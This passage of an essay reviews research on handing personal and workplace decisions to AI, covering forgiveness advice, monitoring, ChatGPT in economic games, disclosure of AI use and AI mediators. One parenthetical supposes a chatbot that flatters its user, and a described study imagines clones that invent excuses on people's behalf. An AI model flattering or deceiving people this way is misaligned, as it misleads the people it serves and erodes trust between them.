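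Peter Railton, who believed that morality is ultimately about doing the most good for everyone, replied in 1984 that a loving husband needn't think about this when he acts, as long as he would change his ways if his devotion were doing serious harm. That seems right, and it leaves an impartial system a small role. Owen might ask such a system whether the money he keeps giving his brother is hurting his own children, but he shouldn't ask it each time his brother rings.

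Partiality is also appropriate only in some decisions. If Ruth were Owen's close friend, she would still have to judge his file as she judged Farida's, because the senior post isn't hers to give away. Williams's example is therefore a reason to keep a machine from ruling on what friends do for each other, but not to keep one out of promotions.

### Forgiveness on recommendation

Suppose Farida apologises to Owen for having snapped at him. Owen gives a system her apology and six years of their messages, and asks what to do. The system estimates a 90% chance that she is sincere and recommends forgiving her. Owen forgives her and tells her why.

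Farida has some reason to be disappointed, because Owen's forgiveness depended on where the system's cut-off happened to be. If the system had put the chance at 60% and advised against forgiving her, he would have stayed angry, even though her remorse and her words would have been the same.

Owen may not even have forgiven her. Philosophers commonly understand forgiveness as giving up resentment for a suitable reason, such as the other person's remorse. The recommendation may give Owen a good reason to behave as if nothing had happened, since the team will work better if he does, but he could follow it and still resent her.

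Owen might also have forgiven her only after a mutual friend told him that she had been miserable all week. That would seem much less strange, because the friend would have told him something about Farida, and he would be responding to her misery. A system could help in the same way by pointing out that her apology makes no excuses. So Owen can take advice about whether to forgive, from a person or a machine, as long as the advice leads him back to Farida. It fails him if he stops at the recommendation. (A chatbot that flattered him might never have recommended forgiveness at all.)

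Sometimes a cold estimate is what is needed. If Farida had hit Owen for the third time, having apologised after the first two, an accurate forecast might protect him from being swayed by his affection for her. He could use it to judge whether it was safe to be alone with her, but forgiving her would be a separate decision, because he could forgive her and still keep away.

### The hidden costs of control

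Handing a decision to a machine can also look like distrust. The best-known experiment on how people respond to signals of distrust involved no machine. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) paired Swiss students and gave one in each pair, the agent, 120 points. The agent could give any number of these to the other student, the principal, who received two points for each one given. Beforehand, the principal chose whether to leave the agent free or require a minimum gift of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the group.

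A purely selfish agent would give nothing if left free and exactly the minimum if one were imposed, so a principal who expected selfishness would always impose a minimum. The agents said in advance what they would give in each situation.

| Available minimum | Average gift if left free | Average gift if the minimum was imposed | Principals who imposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 | 26% |
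| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 | 29% |
| 20 | 17.4 | 25.4 | 52% |

Imposing a minimum of 5 halved both the average gift and the principal's earnings. It forced the most selfish agents to give something, but most agents gave less than they would have given freely. Only the minimum of 20 was high enough to make up for this. When asked how they felt about being controlled, most of the agents who had reacted badly called it a signal of distrust. They were right, since principals who imposed a minimum expected less from uncontrolled agents than other principals did.

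In a further version, the experimenters imposed the minimum of 10, and agents gave about 29 points on average, compared with 17.5 when the principal had chosen the same minimum. Agents seem to have resented their own partner's decision to impose it.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the versions with the two lower minimums four times, with 476 people, and reported in 2012 that the hidden costs were usually too small to outweigh the benefits of control. So control can cause resentment, but it won't necessarily leave an employer worse off.

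The experiment fits the promotion only loosely. The minimum gift restricted what the agent could do, but here the system restricts Ruth, since Owen and Farida were never going to make the choice. If her boss requires only her to use the system, she will probably conclude that he thinks she is careless or unfair, and she may put less effort into knowing her team. She could infer much less about his opinion of her from a rule that applied to every manager in the firm. If Ruth brings in the system herself, she can truthfully say, without insulting anyone, that she doubts her own consistency.

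The experiment fits better if the system also monitors the candidates, for example by timing their replies to clients. Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek studied such monitoring in four experiments published in 2024. In one, people thought up ideas for a theme park while either a research assistant or an AI system appeared to watch them. More than 30% of those watched by AI criticised the monitoring, compared with about 7% of those watched by a person, and the AI group also produced fewer ideas. People objected less to AI monitoring when its purpose was to help them improve. Ruth could therefore reduce the resentment by showing Owen and Farida what the system recorded and letting them use it to improve, provided she sincerely wants to help them.

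### When ChatGPT plays for somebody else

*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a language model makes one side's decisions. In the study, 2,905 people played five games for money, and in each game ChatGPT might decide on behalf of one player. That player still received the winnings, so treating ChatGPT badly took money from a person.

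In the trust game, a sender with 5 points can pass 2 of them to a partner. The 2 points triple to 6, and the partner returns as many as he likes. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by being selfish whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both are selfish. In the stag hunt, cooperating is the best choice only if the other player cooperates too. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 10 points, and the other can refuse, which leaves both with nothing. In the coordination game, players earn more if they pick the same one of five planets.

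| Participants' choices | Partner decides in person | ChatGPT decides for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Sent points in the trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Points returned in the trust game, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Offered in the ultimatum game, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Picked the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |

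People were less trusting, less generous and less cooperative in every game when they knew ChatGPT was deciding. The differences were consistent but not huge. Previous experience with ChatGPT didn't significantly reduce the effect, and neither did letting players tune ChatGPT to their preferences by answering seven questions about their personality.

Some of this caution was justified, because ChatGPT returned few points to senders in the trust game, although it often sent points itself. In the stag hunt, however, it always cooperated. A participant who also cooperated earned 8 points, as did the person ChatGPT was playing for. A participant who held back earned 5 and left that person with 1. Participants couldn't learn this, because they got no feedback between games.

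Dvorak and colleagues found no significant difference in how considerately people treated a partner who chose to hand a decision to ChatGPT and one whose decision ChatGPT took over at random (0.53 and 0.55 on an index of considerate choices). If people resented being handed over to a machine, they should have treated the first partner more harshly. The drop in trust therefore seems to come mainly from doubts about ChatGPT, not from feeling slighted by the partner. People might react differently to a friend, since strangers in an online game don't owe each other a personal decision.

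When participants couldn't tell whether a person or ChatGPT had decided, they behaved as if it had been a person, even though they correctly expected other players to delegate decisions to ChatGPT often. Players delegated 41% of decisions when they could do so secretly and 38% when they had to do so openly. In four of the five games, 647 other people who saw a human decision next to one of ChatGPT's did no better than guessing which was which. They did better when they could also read the written reasons for each decision, because ChatGPT's were more technical.

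This was the ChatGPT of January 2023, and people who deal with a newer model repeatedly may learn how it behaves. But the incentive for secrecy is uncomfortable whatever the model. Disclosing the use of AI caused the loss of trust, so people who want others to treat them well have a reason to hide it.

### Apologies and love letters

In *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025) report six studies with 3,935 British participants on how people judge those who use AI for a task. Participants criticized people fairly little for using AI to write code or plan a daily schedule, but saw those who used it for love letters, apologies or wedding vows as less caring, less authentic, less trustworthy and lazier. According to a University of Kent summary with the same title, they held these views even when the users finished the text themselves,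 gave good reasons for using AI and were honest about it.

The participants might simply be snobbish about a new tool. In February 2023 an office at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee sent students a letter of consolation after a mass shooting at another university. The letter credited ChatGPT at the end, and many students were offended. The Prindle Institute (2023) points out that an administrator would normally draft such a letter by looking up similar ones, which isn't very different from what ChatGPT does. It concludes that the lack of a human author is not the main reason for the unease. People also copy lines from poems into love letters, and few recipients mind.

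Claessens and colleagues have a better explanation, that people treat effort as evidence of caring. Readers learn less from an apology, as from a reference letter, if it took half a minute to generate. The penalty will therefore sometimes be unfair. A dyslexic woman who spends two hours working out with a chatbot how to say she is sorry has made more effort than most people who write their own apologies.

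The effort of writing may also help writers understand themselves. *The Machine Speaks*, a viewpoint from 2024, examines how letting machines speak for us affects self-knowledge as well as relationships. Farida might realize only while struggling with the second paragraph of her apology that she was angry about the promotion and had taken it out on Owen. If she accepted a chatbot's first draft instead, the apology might be well written but address the wrong thing.

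AI can also improve how people treat one another. *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (2023) describes an experiment with smart replies, the short answers that a messaging program suggests. People judged partners harshly if they suspected them of using smart replies, but when partners actually used more smart replies, people found them more cooperative, felt closer to them and wrote more warmly in return. *Human 2.0?* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which AI suggestions made people's replies to those seeking emotional support more empathetic, especially if the writers had found this hard before. The trial measured the empathy expressed in the replies, not whether the writers felt it, but a lonely person still gains something from a kinder reply.

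### Whether to admit it

These results put honest users of AI in a difficult position, and the same applies at work. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, with more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that he used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less after a similar disclosure. Saying that a human had reviewed the work, or that AI had only proofread it, didn't prevent the loss of trust. Trust fell further when someone else revealed the AI use.

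This can give designers a reason to hide their use of AI. Suppose a client's trust in a designer starts at 100. If she admits to using AI, it falls to 80, in line with the experiment. If she hides it and someone exposes her, suppose it falls to 60. If the probability of exposure is q, hiding it leaves her with 100 − 40q on average, which is more than 80 when q is below 50%. Exposure will become less likely as AI text and images become harder to recognise. When q is below 50%, a designer who cares only about her clients' trust will keep quiet, and clients who realise this will start to suspect even designers who have used no AI.

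Schilke and Reimann don't know whether disclosing AI use will keep lowering trust, but they write in an article on a University of Arizona site that disclosure may seem less suspect as AI becomes more common. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* attributes the loss of trust to a feeling that using AI departs from a norm of human work, and that norm could change. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, a study of news readers, found that not every statement about AI use lowered their trust, and that about two thirds of participants preferred a detailed statement.

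A further step is a "clone", an AI system that uses someone's personal data to speak as that person would. For *Social Media Clones* (2025), Liu, Shirvani and colleagues interviewed 32 social media users about eight possible uses, including one in which the clone invents and sends excuses for declining invitations. The users liked the convenience but thought that clones would make people online more sceptical of each other. Some also expected to start behaving more like their clones so that nobody would notice a difference. Most of the clones were only described in a booklet, so the interviews record what people expect. The expected scepticism is plausible, because someone who knows that her friends use clones for excuses can no longer assume that a polite refusal is sincere.

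### AI's presence and its judgment

Most of these experiments vary whether AI is involved and measure how people treat one another. They don't test whether trusting a machine's decisions leads to trust displacement. In the study by Dvorak and colleagues, participants thought ChatGPT was less trustworthy than people, so their behaviour shows how distrust of a machine affects the way people treat the person using it. Claessens and colleagues measured what people infer from a machine-written apology, and participants didn't have to believe that the machine apologises well.

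A direct test would be to give two groups the same machine arbiter, convince only one group that it was very accurate, and later remove it from both. If people in the convinced group then trusted each other less than people in the other group did, confidence in the machine's judgment would be the likely cause.

In the closest experiment so far, people could find out that machines made better partners. In *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives* (2025), Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues had 675 people play an extended trust game. In each round, a selector with 10 points could ask each of two candidates a question, read the answers, and then keep the points or invest them in one candidate. Invested points tripled to 30, and the candidate had already decided how many of these to return.

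In some groups, half the candidates were bots running on GPT-4o with no instructions about strategy. The bots returned 19.1 points on average and the people 11.4, so a selector gained about 9 points by investing in a bot and about 1 by investing in a person. The bots were also easy to spot in principle, because their messages were more than twice as long as people's. Yet selectors who hadn't been told about the bots chose people 53% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

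They had noticed that some candidates were generous, but not which ones, so they credited people with some of the machines' generosity. In the first round they expected a person to return 11.8 points, close to the real average of 12.9. By the last round they expected 13.7, but people were returning only 9.7, so on average they lost money when they trusted a person. This is nearly the opposite of trust displacement, since the machines led people to expect more generosity from each other than they received.

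In a second study, Jiang and colleagues labelled the bots for half the groups. Selectors initially avoided them, choosing people 59% of the time in the first two rounds. But they learned, and in the last five rounds they chose people only 42% of the time. They shifted to the bots even though their expectations of people did not fall measurably compared with those in the groups without labels.

That is some evidence for a weaker version of the fear. People can start to prefer machines without thinking any worse of one another, and the people they pass over lose the chance to show they are reliable. But the selectors were playing a short game about money with strangers, and they relied on the bots' generosity, not on the bots' judgments of other people. Competition from more generous bots also didn't measurably change how generous the human candidates were, at least over ten rounds or so.

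### Rules between strangers

So far the machine has mostly come between people who could have dealt with each other directly. Strangers often can't, and may be able to cooperate only because a system watches both sides. In *AI and Trust* (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier distinguishes interpersonal trust from social trust. Interpersonal trust is confidence in somebody's character and intentions, and it rests on morals and reputation. Social trust is confidence that strangers will behave predictably, and it rests on laws and on technology that constrains them. You can ask a friend to take a parcel across town or pay the post office to do it, but only the post office can deliver parcels for millions of people.

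Ride-hailing is Schneier's main example of technology at work. Driving a taxi used to be one of the most dangerous jobs in the United States. Uber records the journey and lets the driver and passenger rate each other, so two strangers can share a car late at night. By Baier's distinction this is reliance, not trust, and Schneier himself calls it only reliability and predictability. It is still very valuable, for example to a woman who is new to a city and has no friends there to drive her home.

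The hidden costs of control may be low in such cases. Uber monitors every driver and passenger, so neither has singled out the other as suspicious. Similarly, agents gave generously when the experimenters themselves had imposed the minimum. If a passenger pointed her own camera at the driver, he might well take offence.

Monitoring doesn't make strangers safe, though. The New York Times reported in August 2025 that Uber received a report of sexual assault or misconduct in the United States about every eight minutes between 2017 and 2022. The reports involved a tiny fraction of several billion journeys, and many were about things like comments or flirting, but a large number of people were still frightened. Schneier also concedes that systems like this build in bias and ignore context. A driver whose rating falls because he has a foreign accent may have nobody to explain it to.

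He also worries that people will trust a system that talks like a friend as they would trust a friend, while the company behind it profits from them. He thinks AI can become a trustworthy service, provided that governments regulate the companies, but can never be a friend. This suggests that whether a machine should decide or speak between people depends partly on how well they know each other. In a firm of 40,000, where the people deciding have never met the candidates, a promotion system replaces little more than one stranger's impression of another. On Ruth's small team, it replaces the judgment of someone who has worked beside Owen and Farida for years.

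### Mediators

A machine can also help people settle a question without deciding it for them. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator with small groups in Britain that were discussing divisive political questions. Each member wrote an opinion, and a language model drafted several statements that the whole group might accept. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system presented the winner of a simulated vote based on those predictions. The members then criticised that statement, and the system revised it.

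More than 5,700 people took part in the research. In a direct comparison, participants preferred the AI's statement to one by a human mediator 56% of the time, and they rated the AI's statements as clearer and less biased. Agreement within groups also rose by about eight percentage points. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the result doesn't show that the system is better than a professional mediator. Agreement also doesn't mean that a group is right, because the system didn't check facts and all five members can be mistaken.

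Later trials involved people with more at stake. Between April and July 2024, Andrew Konya and colleagues used language models and online discussions to look for common ground among about 138 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. The process, reported in 2025, produced joint statements that at least 84% of participants on each side supported. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, proposed and voted on ideas for the area's future, and a language model from Google's Jigsaw unit helped sort and summarise them. More than half of roughly 4,000 ideas won at least 80% agreement.

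Neither trial had a comparison group, and peacebuilders are unusually keen to agree. Bowling Green's residents must have already agreed on much of what the software identified as common ground. Even so, learning that most of their neighbours want the same things could give people a reason to trust each other more, which is a better result than the experiments that put ChatGPT between people would suggest.

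One likely reason is that these mediators had no power to settle anything. Participants could reject a statement or vote against an idea, and any agreement they reached was with other people. Owen and Farida could use a mediator like this to decide how to divide their work now that he has the senior post. It might tell each of them what the other minds most, which they may be too angry to ask. But it would have to report fairly what each of them had said, and both would need a way to check that it did.
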